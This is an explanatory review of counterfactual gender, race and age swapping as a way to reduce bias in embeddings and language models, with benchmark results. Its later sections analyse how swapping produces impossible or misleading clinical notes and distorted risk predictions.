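One test measures whether male words such as "he" and "brother" lie closer to mathematics and female words closer to art. In the untreated Gigaword embedding, the effect size was 1.32. The naive swap halved it to 0.67, and CDS with name swapping brought it to −0.19, which is not significantly different from zero. A second test uses first names, such as John and Amy, with words about careers and family. The naive swap made no real difference to this effect size, which was 1.74 before and 1.79 after, because it doesn't change names. Swapping names reduced it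 only to 1.45. The gains were smaller on Wikipedia, where the mathematics and art effect fell from 1.64 to 1.58 with the naive swap and to 1.05 with CDS and name swapping.

Indirect bias is harder still, because it links words that no swapping program touches. To measure it, Hall Maudslay and colleagues took the 1,000 words that leaned most strongly male or female in the untreated embedding. They then had an algorithm group these words using only their positions in each treated embedding. If the groups still matched the original male and female sets, the bias had survived. They scored the match from 0 to 1.

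With CDS and name swapping, the score fell by 58% on Gigaword, to 0.420, and by 39% on Wikipedia, to 0.609, an average reduction of 49%. These figures imply that the untreated words split almost perfectly by gender. Only the versions with name swapping made much difference. Names are common and strongly gendered, so a program that changes only words like "he" and "mother" leaves many gender cues in the text. The length of the list can't fully explain the result, because giving the same 5,000 names to the older embedding method reduced the grouping by just 11% on Gigaword and 1% on Wikipedia.

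A second test gave less encouraging results. Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words to predict whether 4,000 others had originally leaned male or female. On the Wikipedia embedding with CDS and name swapping, it was right 88.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. With every other method, the classifier was even more accurate.

The two results are compatible because the words no longer form two obvious clumps, but their positions still contain enough information to sort them. This would be expected if, for example, "receptionist" and "softball" each occur near other words from the same social world, since balancing the pronouns and names around them doesn't change that. It may not be desirable to remove all of this information. Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that "engineer" and "car" may each be associated with men,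 yet be related to one another for reasons that have little to do with gender.

Swapping did preserve the ordinary meaning of gendered words better than the older method. An embedding should still capture analogies such as boy is to girl as nephew is to niece. The untreated Gigaword embedding got 9.3% of such analogies wrong. Swapping lowered the error rate, whereas the best version of the older method raised it to 27.1%.

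### Further training of BERT and GPT-2

Lu and colleagues trained a language model on swapped text from the start, and Hall Maudslay and colleagues did the same with embeddings. Training a modern language model this way is far more expensive, so most later experiments take a finished model and continue training it on swapped text. By then, the model has already learned from much more unswapped text.

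Meade and colleagues trained four models on swapped sentences from Wikipedia. The table gives their results for BERT and GPT-2 before and after this training. The SEAT figures are average effect sizes, ideally zero, and the other two are stereotype scores, ideally 50.

| Model and attribute | SEAT | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gender | 0.620 → 0.722 | 60.28 → 59.61 | 57.25 → 56.11 |
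| GPT-2, gender | 0.113 → 0.480 | 62.65 → 64.02 | 56.87 → 56.87 |
| BERT, race | 0.620 → 0.569 | 57.03 → 56.73 | 62.33 → 56.70 |
| GPT-2, race | 0.448 → 0.139 | 58.90 → 57.31 | 59.69 → 60.66 |
| BERT, religion | 0.492 → 0.339 | 59.70 → 58.37 | 62.86 → 60.00 |
| GPT-2, religion | 0.376 → 0.138 | 63.26 → 63.55 | 62.86 → 51.43 |

Two of the six gender scores improved slightly, three got worse and one stayed the same, even though swapping was designed for gender. Ten of the twelve scores for race and religion improved, which is surprising because racial and religious terms are much harder to swap sensibly.

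Some of the larger changes are less impressive than they look. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 items about religion, so GPT-2's fall from 62.86 to 51.43 means its preference changed on a net 12 sentence pairs. None of SEAT's six gender tests showed significant bias in the original GPT-2, so the method had no measured bias to remove. After training on swapped text, three of the six did. Meade and colleagues took the failure to find bias in the original model as a reason to doubt SEAT.

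The same experiments raise a further doubt about whether swapping itself reduced bias. Meade and colleagues also tested dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a model during training, using a higher dropout rate and unswapped Wikipedia sentences. With dropout, GPT-2's SEAT results were 0.476 for gender, 0.162 for race and 0.134 for religion, and its CrowS-Pairs score for religion fell to 52.38. All four were nearly the same as with swapping. Dropout may itself have reduced bias, but both methods also involved extra training on Wikipedia, which alone could account for much of the change.

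Self-Debias, the most consistent method in the survey, involves no training. It prompts the model to produce discriminatory text, then lowers the probability of the words that the prompt made more likely. It improved every StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs score for BERT and GPT-2. But it works only while a model is generating text and leaves the model unchanged, so it doesn't help someone who wants to fine-tune a less biased model for another task.

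### The cost in language ability

A model can get a better stereotype score just by becoming worse at language. In Meade and colleagues' experiments, swapping slightly lowered StereoSet's language modelling score, from 84.17 to 83.08 for BERT and from 91.01 to 90.36 for GPT-2. GPT-2's perplexity worsened more noticeably, from 30.2 to 35.3, while the corresponding figure for BERT improved, perhaps because of the additional Wikipedia text.

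Parihar and colleagues found a much larger downside when they trained on swapped news commentary. They compared the original models with models trained using plain CDA and Context-CDA, in which a larger model rewrites the swapped sentences and adds context.

| Model | Version | Stereotype score | Language modelling score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Original | 59.95 | 79.87 | 63.96 |
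| BERT | Plain CDA | 58.55 | 68.41 | 56.71 |
| BERT | Context-CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 | 66.48 |
| GPT-2 | Original | 63.17 | 77.46 | 57.04 |
| GPT-2 | Plain CDA | 57.34 | 69.61 | 59.39 |
| GPT-2 | Context-CDA | 56.13 | 75.25 | 66.01 |

Plain CDA improved BERT's stereotype score by 1.4 points but lowered its language modelling score by 11.5 points, leaving its combined StereoSet score worse than without CDA. GPT-2 had a larger reduction in stereotyping, which slightly outweighed its loss in language modelling.

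The richer text in Context-CDA mainly helps the model stay fluent. It recovered about 90% of the fluency BERT had lost and about 70% of what GPT-2 had lost, but had little further effect on bias. BERT's stereotype score improved by another 0.8 points, while GPT-2's CrowS-Pairs score was 50.76, slightly further from the ideal of 50 than plain CDA's 50.01.

The results for INLP, another method in the comparison, show why both scores are necessary. INLP repeatedly removes information from a model's representations that a classifier could use to predict gender. Applied to BERT, it gave a nearly perfect stereotype score of 49.16, but a language modelling score of 50.25, about the same as random guessing. The model could no longer tell a sensible sentence from a meaningless one, so its even treatment of men and women had no practical value.

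Parihar and colleagues also looked at GPT-2's next-word predictions. For each StereoSet sentence about gender, they took the 20 most probable words from a list of about 200 gendered ones. The most common split was 7 male and 13 female words for the original model, and 8 and 12 after either kind of training. This is a small shift toward an even split, at one word in 20.

### Training from the beginning on rewritten text

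Qian and colleagues used their rewriter on the training data for RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, and trained a new model, FairBERTa, from scratch on the result. They did this with 16 gigabytes of text and again with 160. At the smaller size, they also trained a RoBERTa on the unchanged text, which made the comparison unusually well-controlled. At the larger size, they compared FairBERTa with the published RoBERTa.

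The HolisticBias test puts many descriptions of people into template sentences and measures how often a model treats two descriptions significantly differently. With 16 gigabytes of training text, swapping reduced the share for gender from 36.1% to 19.9%, but with 160 gigabytes it reduced the share only from 40.6% to 35.7%. The share of significant associations on SEAT and its word-level forerunner fell from 53.5% to 40.0% with 16 gigabytes and from 60.0% to 36.7% with 160 gigabytes.

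Results for race and age were less consistent. At the larger size, FairBERTa scored worse than RoBERTa for race on CrowS-Pairs (57.6 versus 53.9) but slightly better on HolisticBias. For age, FairBERTa scored worse on HolisticBias at the larger size (41.7% versus 36.4%) and on CrowS-Pairs at the smaller size (63.2 versus 50.6). Qian and colleagues suggest that age is difficult because writers express it in many ways, including dates and numbers that the rewriter may mishandle.

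Training on rewritten text did not make the model less capable. FairBERTa averaged 83.32 on six standard language tasks at the smaller size, compared with 83.26 without rewriting, and 84.65 compared with 84.29 at the larger size. Plain CDA, by contrast, damaged BERT's performance. The difference could be because the rewriter produces more natural sentences than a word list does, or because FairBERTa had no earlier patterns to unlearn. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

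### Swapping or just more training?

Most studies that fine-tune a model on swapped text compare it with the original model, so any difference could come from the swap or from the fine-tuning itself. Görge and colleagues (2025) added a control, a model fine-tuned on a similar amount of unswapped text from the same source. They tested three recent models, the largest of which was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with 8 billion parameters. They trained for ten passes through the text using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it adjusts only a small set of added numbers.

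The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B. RedditBias draws on Reddit comments, BBQ contains questions that the given facts leave unanswered, and HONEST measures hurtful sentence completions. HellaSwag tests general ability. The last two rows come from Görge and colleagues' own test, in which the model finishes sentences like "The nurse is a". The test's representation scores convert directly into the percentages shown.

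| Measure | Best value | Original model | Unswapped text | Basic swap | Careful swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 50 | 64.1 | 60.3 | 63.1 | 62.5 |
| RedditBias | 0 | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.41 | −1.55 |
| BBQ | 0 | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| HONEST | 0 | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.117 | 0.121 |
| HellaSwag | 100 | 60.0 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Female words, stereotypically female jobs | 50% | 71% | 60% | 85% | 74% |
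| Female words, stereotypically male jobs | 50% | 21% | 20% | 64% | 47% |

Training on either kind of swapped text improves all four standard bias scores compared with the original model. But training on unswapped text improves three of the four more, and on HONEST the difference is tiny. Comparing only with the original model would therefore make swapping look more effective than it is. General ability drops in all the fine-tuned versions, so the swap did not cause the drop.

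Results for the two smaller models were also mixed. Llama 3.2 1B did modestly better on CrowS-Pairs and BBQ when trained on swapped rather than unswapped text, but no better on the other two benchmarks. Qwen3-0.6B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did worse on CrowS-Pairs after training with either swap than after ordinary fine-tuning.

On the sentence-completion test, swapping had an effect beyond that of fine-tuning alone. Fine-tuning on unswapped text left the share of female words for stereotypically male jobs, such as engineer, unchanged at 20%. The careful swap raised it to 47%, almost even. But it also raised the share for stereotypically female jobs, and the basic swap raised that share to 85%. The model learned to use more female words for both groups of jobs, as expected, because the program changed men into women but never the reverse.

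Görge and colleagues also removed about 13,000 strongly stereotyped sentences from the swapped versions, so swapping wasn't the only difference from the control. They suggest that their training set of 18.7 million tokens (words or pieces of words) may be too small to undo what a model learned from vastly more text. Both Llama models were raw models, with no post-training. Post-training changes how often a model describes people as female, so the figures for these models may not hold for the assistants most people use.

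### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the measurements. Meade and colleagues reported a language modelling score of 91.01 and a CrowS-Pairs score of 56.87 for the original GPT-2, while Parihar and colleagues reported 77.46 and 51.52. They may have used different model sizes or scoring rules. The gaps between their scores are bigger than most of the effects either group attributes to swapping, so a score from one paper can't serve as the baseline for another. Meade and colleagues also cite evidence that StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores vary between training runs of the same kind of model, so a one-point change on either test is too small to interpret.

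How much a model has already learned also seems to matter. Swapping has reduced bias most clearly in systems that learned from swapped text throughout their training on a task or a corpus. Results are weaker when a finished model is then trained on a comparatively small amount of swapped text. The amount of training text may matter even for a model trained on swapped text from the start. In Qian and colleagues' results, the gender improvement on HolisticBias was about 16 points with 16 gigabytes of text and 5 points with ten times as much. This is only weak evidence, because they tested just two sizes and the comparison model at the larger size was an older, already published one.

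The results also depend on the text. The same swapping program worked better on Gigaword than on Wikipedia in nearly all of Hall Maudslay and colleagues' tests. They note that Wikipedia uses different language to describe women's and men's lives. These differences go beyond names and pronouns, so a program that changes "he" to "she" in a biography leaves the others in place.

The length of training can determine which method looks better. Parihar and colleagues measured their models after every pass through the data. BERT's bias scores kept falling for dozens of passes, and Context-CDA overtook plain CDA only after 75 to 85 passes. GPT-2's CrowS-Pairs score came close to 50 early on and then fluctuated around that level. Llama-3.2-1B's scores levelled off after about 25 passes. Stopping at 20 passes would have led to different conclusions about the three models. Training for so many passes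 on a limited set of stiff, mechanically altered sentences may also explain why plain CDA damaged language ability so much more here than in Meade and colleagues' experiments.

### From better scores to better behaviour on tasks

Developers usually fine-tune a model again before using it for a task, and this can undo earlier debiasing. Lu and colleagues saw this with the older embedding method: when they removed the gender direction before training the second coreference system, the system relearned most of the bias, and the final reduction was only 15%. Meade and colleagues think that fine-tuning also restores useful information, which would explain why their treated models did about as well as the originals on standard tasks. If so, it can presumably restore stereotypes too.

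*How Far Can It Go?* (Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues, 2023) found, according to Görge and colleagues' summary, that methods like CDA often hide a model's bias and have limited effect once the model is fine-tuned for a task. Parihar and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They fine-tuned their treated models on three tasks, including guessing occupations from the Bias in Bios collection, and measured the gap between men and women. Although Context-CDA had a ten-point advantage over plain CDA in language modelling, it did better on only one task with BERT and about equally well on the others.

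The alternative is to swap attributes in the training examples for the task itself. Karri and Mallireddy (2025) tried this in *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems*, using a classifier for short sentences about people's jobs. A simple swap reduced the performance gap between male and female examples from 7.2% to 0.7%, while accuracy fell from 96.7% to 95.6%. Having a language model write varied versions of the swapped sentences gave a gap of 1.9% and an accuracy of 99.1%. Short, controlled sentences are easy material, so these results are weak evidence of how the method would do on longer documents.

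Qian and colleagues provide the best comparison, because they used rewritten text at either stage, at both, or at neither. They then ran a swap test on five tasks, which included judging whether a film review is positive and whether two questions mean the same thing. These are the average flip rates, counting only examples that mention a person's group:

| Rewritten text used for | 16 GB models | 160 GB models |
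|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 4.75% | 4.66% |
| First training only | 4.25% | 3.57% |
| Task fine-tuning only | 4.08% | 3.23% |
| Both stages | 3.39% | 3.19% |

Some of the benefit of the first stage survived ordinary fine-tuning. But rewriting the task examples helped more at both model sizes, and it takes far less computation than retraining a language model. For the larger models, doing both gave almost no further benefit. The gain is about 15 fewer changed answers per thousand examples.

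The test isn't independent of the training, because the same rewriter produced the training text and the test pairs. If it tends to choose certain names or make certain mistakes, the models have already been trained on those patterns. A changed answer isn't always a sign of bias either, since a faulty rewrite can alter a sentence's meaning. The improvement also didn't extend to every case. On RTE, a small set of examples that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the larger RoBERTa's flip rate rose from 4.03% to 6.45% after fine-tuning on rewritten examples. Average accuracy on the unaltered test questions fell slightly, from 84.29 to 83.91.

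## Why does swapping produce impossible medical notes?

A swapped medical note can be grammatically correct and still describe an impossible patient. Most of the text in these experiments came from encyclopedia articles, news and short sentences about jobs, where a swapped sentence is usually believable, even if it is false. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) reports a check of 500 sentences from a simple word-swapping program. Only 22 (4.4%) were incorrect, mostly because a pronoun no longer matched a name, as when the baseball pitcher Onelki Garcia became "she".

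### Where the objection comes from

The usual example is nearly as old as the method and comes from outside medicine. Sun and colleagues warned in their 2019 review that blind swapping turns "she gave birth" into "he gave birth". They credited this to Madaan and colleagues (2018), who looked for stereotypes in the plots of Hindi films in *Analyze, Detect and Remove Gender Stereotyping from Bollywood Movies* and tried to generate less biased versions, partly by exchanging the lead actor and actress.

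Hall Maudslay and colleagues ran into the same problem in the word list, where "uterus" and "breastfeed" have no male counterpart. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a man who has hot flashes because of menopause. It cites Sun and colleagues for the point, although their review's example is about giving birth. None of these remarks shows how often such sentences occur.

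*Counter-GAP* (2023), a test of how models interpret pronouns, defines a swapped text as invalid if it contradicts common sense, or if its meaning has shifted so far that the correct answer changes or becomes unclear. A note describing a man with menopause is invalid for the first reason. A believable text can still be invalid for the second reason if the swap changes the correct answer.

A program has many more chances to go wrong with clinical text. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test of triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. Before swapping genders, they discarded every case containing any of a long list of sex-linked terms. The list covers pregnancy, genitals, conditions such as endometriosis, certain cancers, hormones, and procedures such as vasectomy. The filter left 166 of 195 posts from a medical forum on Reddit,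 and only 59 of 100 summaries of cancer patients.

Those figures overstate the problem somewhat, because the list also contains "thyroid", "period" and "ultrasound", which can appear in anyone's record. Cancer is also an extreme case, since several common cancers affect organs that only one sex usually has. Even so, a fault that is rare in news text could affect a large share of the records in some hospital departments.

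### One note, line by line

The note below is invented. The program uses an ordinary list of word pairs, including Mrs/Mr, she/he, husband/wife and mother/father, and grammar tags to handle "her" correctly.

| Original | After the swap | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sex: F | Sex: F | The list has no entry for "F" |
| Mrs Jones, 52F, here with her husband. | Mr Jones, 52F, here with his wife. | The title and the shorthand disagree |
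| G2P2. | G2P2. | This means two pregnancies and two births |
| She had a hysterectomy in 2019 for fibroids. | He had a hysterectomy in 2019 for fibroids. | Surgeons have removed a man's uterus |
| Takes oestradiol for hot flushes. | Takes oestradiol for hot flushes. | This is a treatment for menopause |
| Hb 12.4 g/dL (12.0–15.5), normal. | Hb 12.4 g/dL (12.0–15.5), normal. | The range is for women |
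| Her mother had breast cancer at 44. | His father had breast cancer at 44. | The family history is different |

The program changed three of the seven lines, and all seven now contain errors. For example, "G2P2", which records two pregnancies and two births, became wrong when the program changed the patient to Mr Jones.

A note that gives a man a hysterectomy is the kind of error Sun and colleagues had in mind. Such notes also distort the data as a whole. Suppose a hospital has 100 notes about hysterectomy patients, all of them women. Counterfactual data augmentation adds 100 copies about men, so half of the hysterectomy patients in the training text are now men. Counterfactual data substitution gives roughly the same proportion.

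"Mr Jones, 52F" is a different kind of fault because the note contradicts itself. The shorthand is common. One of the forum posts in Gourabathina and colleagues' data begins "28F, ex-smoker", and the cancer summaries keep gender in a separate field, so their instructions for removing gender have to cover both. In a hospital database, the sex field may be in a different file from the note, so a program that edits the text can easily miss it.

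Changing the patient's sex in only part of a record can affect a model's predictions more than changing it throughout. In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict the urgency levels that nurses had recorded at a hospital in Bordeaux. The hospital's records combine free text with a sex field. Swapping the patient's sex in both the text and the field changed 8.4% of the model's predictions. Swapping it only in the text changed 18.7%, and swapping it only in the field changed 31.9%.

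When Guerra-Adames and colleagues changed only the text, the predictions shifted towards greater urgency whether men became women or women became men. If the model had simply treated one sex as more urgent, the two swaps should have had opposite effects. A mismatch between the text and the field would explain the pattern better. However, Guerra-Adames and colleagues also describe the field-only test as one in which the model used no text, so some of the difference could come from missing information.

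In the last line of the note, the program has given Mr Jones a more unusual family history than Mrs Jones had. This is easy to overlook because men do get breast cancer, but the disease is rare in men, and a case in a close male relative is a reason to consider testing for an inherited mutation. Changing "husband" to "wife" does no harm here, but if the original note had mentioned the husband's vasectomy, the new note would describe a wife who had had a vasectomy, which is impossible.

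Some notes are about two people. *MEDEQUALQA* (2025), a test of bias in medical question answering, includes a question whose patient is a male newborn with an injured shoulder. His 26-year-old mother had a prolonged labour. Swapping gendered words from a list would make the baby a girl, as intended, but would also make the mother a 26-year-old man. A rewriter that follows one person through the text, like the one Qian and colleagues trained, is designed to avoid this.

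Finally, the swapped note still reveals the patient's original sex. Readers will conclude from the pregnancies, the hysterectomy and the oestradiol that the patient was probably a woman, and a model can learn to do the same. These clues are proxies for gender, like those De-Arteaga and colleagues found in online biographies.

The haemoglobin result is the least obvious clue and perhaps the most troublesome error. Common thresholds for anaemia are 12.0 g/dL for women and 13.0 g/dL for men. A result of 12.4 is normal for Mrs Jones but indicates mild anaemia in Mr Jones, yet it is still described as normal in his note. If the laboratory had labelled the range "women", the program would have changed the label to "men" and created a false reference range. A person checking the swapped notes would immediately notice a man with a hysterectomy, but could easily miss a wrong threshold in a line of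 numbers.

### Why changing the words is not enough

A longer list would fix "52F". Most of the other faults have a common cause, which is that a person's sex affects a note by several routes:

- sex → anatomy → pregnancies, operations and drugs → the note
- sex → hormones → haemoglobin and its normal range → the note
- sex and gender → how people treat the patient, and what the clinician asks and writes down → the note
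- sex and gender → "Mrs", "she" and "F" → the note

The program changes only the last route. If Mrs Jones had been male from birth, all four would have been different.

The same point can be put in symbols. Let $u$ stand for everything about the patient that doesn't depend on sex, such as the town she grew up in. Let $W_s$ be the words that name sex $s$, and let $C_s(u)$ be the rest of the note. For a patient of sex $s$, the true counterfactual note and the swapped note are

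$$\text{true: } \big(W_{s'},\, C_{s'}(u)\big) \qquad \text{swapped: } \big(W_{s'},\, C_{s}(u)\big)$$

where $s'$ is the other sex. The two are identical only if $C_{s'}(u) = C_s(u)$, which means that the patient's sex made no difference to anything else in the note.

Swapping sometimes produces a plausible note. One of Gourabathina and colleagues' cases is a 66-year-old man with heart failure and COPD, a chronic lung disease, who becomes short of breath the day after a hip replacement. Sex may affect how likely someone is to need a new hip or to develop lung disease, but changing "male" to "female" and "he" to "she" still gives an ordinary patient.

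Nobody knows what $C_{s'}(u)$ would be for Mrs Jones. A male Jones would have had no pregnancies and almost certainly no hysterectomy. He might have had a different operation or none, and he might not have gone to the doctor at all. A skilled clinician could write many plausible notes for him, but nothing in the original note shows which is right. Hall Maudslay and colleagues' observation about "uterus" applies to events as well as words, because a hysterectomy has no male counterpart either.

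Using a large language model to make the swap doesn't remove the difficulty, because the model is usually told to leave medical content unchanged. The prompt in MEDEQUALQA tells the model to change pronouns and titles but not medical facts, numbers or diagnoses. Gourabathina and colleagues' prompt also requires the other medical content to stay exactly as written. Two reviewers who checked rewritten notes for Guerra-Adames and colleagues counted a rewrite as correct if it changed every reference to gender and nothing else, so "He had a hysterectomy in 2019 for fibroids" would count as correct.

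The rule isolates the effect of the gender words. If the rewriter could also change the medical facts, the tested model might be right to answer differently. But keeping the facts fixed can produce a note that describes a patient who could not exist.

In ordinary text, the point of swapping is to change the gendered words and leave the rest of the sentence alone. Qian and colleagues deliberately kept words like "surgeon" and "pink", which are linked to gender only through statistics or stereotypes, because they wanted to break those links. Their method weakens every association with gender in the same way, including some that people might want to keep. They chose this partly because deciding which associations are harmful is often subjective. The same rule produces both "she is a surgeon" and "he had a hysterectomy", and a program that only looks up words can't distinguish them.

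The word "counterfactual" can make this limitation easy to miss. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, which tested models on social care records from England, describes a fair model as one that would give the same output if a person's demographic attribute were different but their circumstances were otherwise identical. This describes a swapped record well, but it is narrower than the definition from Kusner and colleagues that the study cites.

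Guerra-Adames and colleagues are more careful about the difference. They call their method a sensitivity analysis and don't claim to estimate causal effects. They also accept that a patient's sex may have influenced what the staff wrote. Suppose a nurse described a woman with chest pain as "anxious", but would have described a man with the same symptoms as "in severe pain". The swapped note would describe an anxious man, so swapping would preserve both the woman's biology and the bias it was meant to remove.

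Feder, Wald and colleagues propose using knowledge of what causes what in the data to guide how counterfactual text is created. They consider this appropriate where an attribute and the correct answer are only spuriously correlated, meaning they occur together in the data without a real connection. Stereotypes about occupations fit that description much better than most of Mrs Jones's note does.

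### Race, age and religion

Swapping race rarely produces an impossible statement, because race isn't tied to reproductive organs. A white patient with sickle cell disease, for example, is unusual in many countries but possible. The greater difficulty is that race can influence a note without being mentioned. Gourabathina and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Adam and colleagues that found detectable differences in clinical notes by race. Changing "Black" to "white" would leave such differences in place.

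Names complicate swapping because they can signal both race and gender. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that assign triage levels, changes a 59-year-old woman called Keisha to a 59-year-old man called DeShawn. The new name is meant to keep the apparent race the same. But the name and the gender word change together, so either could cause a different triage level.

Age is the hardest of the three to swap, because it affects almost everything in a medical record. Qian and colleagues' age groups range from under 18 to 65 and over, and their program picks the new group at random. That works for a sentence about someone's hobbies, but it could turn the patient with the new hip into an eight-year-old with COPD and heart failure. Small changes are safer, though even a few years can alter a child's drug dose or an adult's eligibility for screening.

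Swapping religion produces the fewest impossible notes. Religion affects care mostly through beliefs and customs, such as fasting or refusing certain treatments. If "Jehovah's Witness, declines blood transfusion" becomes "Catholic, declines blood transfusion", the patient's decision loses its usual explanation, but a Catholic could still make it.

### Records that only look impossible

"He is pregnant" can be true, because a transgender man (a man whose recorded sex at birth was female) may still have a uterus and ovaries. He can need a cervical smear or give birth. A transgender woman can have prostate cancer. Some intersex people, whose bodies don't fit the usual definitions of male and female, also have organs not expected for their recorded sex. In persistent Müllerian duct syndrome, for example, a person with male external anatomy has a uterus, which surgeons sometimes discover during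 a hernia operation.

Medical software and research often don't account for these patients. Deb and colleagues examined 84 online calculators and found none that offered more than two options for sex or gender. They warn that unclear definitions could lead to errors for transgender and non-binary patients. One of their examples is a score that takes sex into account when estimating the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat, so a wrong entry could affect the decision to prescribe a blood thinner. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* also treats sex as either male or female, and acknowledges that this excludes intersex variation and later changes to the sex on a person's record.

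Rules against impossible cases can exclude the same people. *Enabling Scalable Evaluation of Bias Patterns in Medical LLMs* (2024) describes a program that writes patient cases for testing. It produced no pregnant men and no women with prostate cancer, combinations the paper calls "biologically infeasible". *FairMedQA* (2025), a set of exam questions for detecting bias, leaves out any question in which the patient's sex or race might affect the diagnosis, since a question about a woman with a gynaecological condition has no suitable male version.

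Leaving such cases out of a test is defensible, because the test needs pairs of patients who should get the same answer. Applying a similar rule to training data is riskier. A program that deletes every sentence in which "he" is pregnant removes sentences about real transgender patients along with the mistakes. Because these patients are few, the deletion would hardly affect a model's average accuracy, and the developers might never notice.

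Qian and colleagues kept the mismatched passages, which avoids treating any kind of patient as impossible, but a swapped record doesn't closely resemble a transgender man's. Mr Jones takes oestradiol for menopause, whereas many transgender men take testosterone, which usually raises haemoglobin. His sex field and pronouns disagree because the program missed one of them, and nothing in his history mentions a transition. Swapping also overstates how many hysterectomy patients are transgender men, because it makes half of all hysterectomy patients male.

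Swapping can also erase real records of pregnant men. A true record that reads "He is 20 weeks pregnant" becomes "She is 20 weeks pregnant", which looks more ordinary but is false. Data augmentation still keeps the original, but data substitution would keep only about five of every ten such records.

A note about a pregnant man may describe a real patient or be the result of a swap, and readers can't tell which from the text alone. If the developers record which notes they altered, they can reject a doubtful swap without deleting a real record that looks the same.

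## When should a patient's sex change the model's answer?

Training on a swapped note can teach a model something false even when the note describes a possible patient. Suppose a note reads, "A 58-year-old man has had tightness in his chest on stairs for a month," and its label shows whether a doctor diagnosed coronary heart disease within a year. Changing "man" to "woman" and "his" to "her" gives a sentence that could appear in any clinic's records. But the label records what happened to the man. Because the woman doesn't exist, nobody knows what would have happened to her, and counterfactual data augmentation gives her the man's outcome.

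In coreference data, it is safe to assume that a swap preserves the label, because the label describes the sentence itself. Medical labels often describe something outside the note, such as a later diagnosis, a death or a readmission, so rereading the note after a swap won't show whether the label is still correct. Garg and colleagues call swaps that should change the answer "asymmetric counterfactuals", and they warn that requiring equal predictions for them can harm the more vulnerable group.

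### The pooled risk

Let $s$ be the sex that the gender words indicate, $x$ everything else in the note, and $y$ the outcome. A model that predicts probabilities makes the smallest average error by giving each kind of note the share of its training copies that have the outcome. Two-sided augmentation gives every $x$ a male and a female version with the same $y$, so the male versions carry the outcomes of both men and women. If $n$ counts the original notes, the share of male versions with the outcome is

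$$\frac{n(x, \text{man}, y) + n(x, \text{woman}, y)}{n(x, \text{man}) + n(x, \text{woman})} = P(y \mid x) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, s)$$

The female versions give the same result. This pooled risk is the average of the two sexes' risks, weighted by each sex's share of these patients.

Suppose 100 notes are alike except for the patient's sex. Eighty are for men, who have a 5% risk of a disease, so 4 men have it. The other 20 are for women, who have a 20% risk, so 4 women have it. The pooled risk is 8 cases in 100 notes, or 8%. That overstates the men's risk by 3 percentage points and understates the women's by 12. The error is larger for women because there are fewer of them, so their outcomes have less weight in the average.

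If a clinic orders further tests for anyone with a predicted risk above 10%, a model trained on the original notes would flag all 20 women, including the 4 who are ill, while a model trained on the augmented notes would flag nobody. Two common checks would not reveal the mistake, because the second model's average prediction of 8% matches the overall rate of disease and its flip rate in a swap test is zero.

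The result depends on the kind of swapping. The table shows results for several procedures applied to the same 100 notes. The figures for the two random procedures are averages.

| Training text | Male notes (cases) | Risk learned for men | Female notes (cases) | Risk learned for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original notes | 80 (4) | 5% | 20 (4) | 20% |
| Originals plus swapped copies (CDA) | 100 (8) | 8% | 100 (8) | 8% |
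| Random half swapped (CDS) | 50 (4) | 8% | 50 (4) | 8% |
| Swapped copies only | 20 (4) | 20% | 80 (4) | 5% |
| Half of the men changed to women | 40 (2) | 5% | 60 (6) | 10% |

Counterfactual data substitution gives the same 8% as augmentation, with half as many notes. Training only on swapped copies gives men the women's risk and women the men's. The last row follows the one-directional procedure that Görge and colleagues used to balance a corpus. This procedure leaves the men's risk correct but halves the women's.

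No cleverer model can avoid this cost while treating the two groups alike. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, state a limit for classifiers that answer yes or no. If a classifier says yes equally often in two groups, its error rates $e_0$ and $e_1$ must satisfy

$$e_0 + e_1 \ge |\pi_0 - \pi_1|$$

where $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the shares of each group that have the disease. For the 100 notes, the two error rates must add up to at least 15 percentage points. Sending nobody for tests gives 5% plus 20%, or 25. The limit applies here because the notes are otherwise identical, so a model that ignores the gender words has to treat both groups the same. Real notes from men and women differ in other ways, and a model trained on swapped text can still use those differences.

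Parikh and colleagues also ran experiments on chest X-rays, looking for fluid in the lungs and for an enlarged heart. They removed half of the women who had each condition, which created a large difference in prevalence between the sexes, and then trained models to hide the patient's sex in their internal representations. The models still ranked sick patients above healthy ones almost as well as before, with AUROC, a measure of ranking on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, falling by only 0.01. But the predicted risks became much less accurate for men and women. In the 100 notes, predictions are 3 points too high for men and 12 too low for women, so the difference between the errors for men and women is 15 points. In the X-ray experiments, this difference rose from 1 point to 10 for fluid in the lungs and from 1 to 7 for an enlarged heart.

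The results were mixed. On the X-rays, hiding the patient's sex roughly halved the gap in error rates between men and women, but in four of five non-medical datasets, hiding sex or race widened the gap between groups. The methods removed the information only partly, and the difference in prevalence was artificial, so these results are a poor guide to the size of the effects in a real hospital.

### Which models does a bad swap harm?

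Swapping does no harm if men and women with otherwise identical notes have the same risk, since averaging two equal risks changes nothing. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) proves that augmentation with exact counterfactuals produces the best classifier when the attribute and the answer are only spuriously correlated, but the correlation between a patient's sex and the answer is often real.

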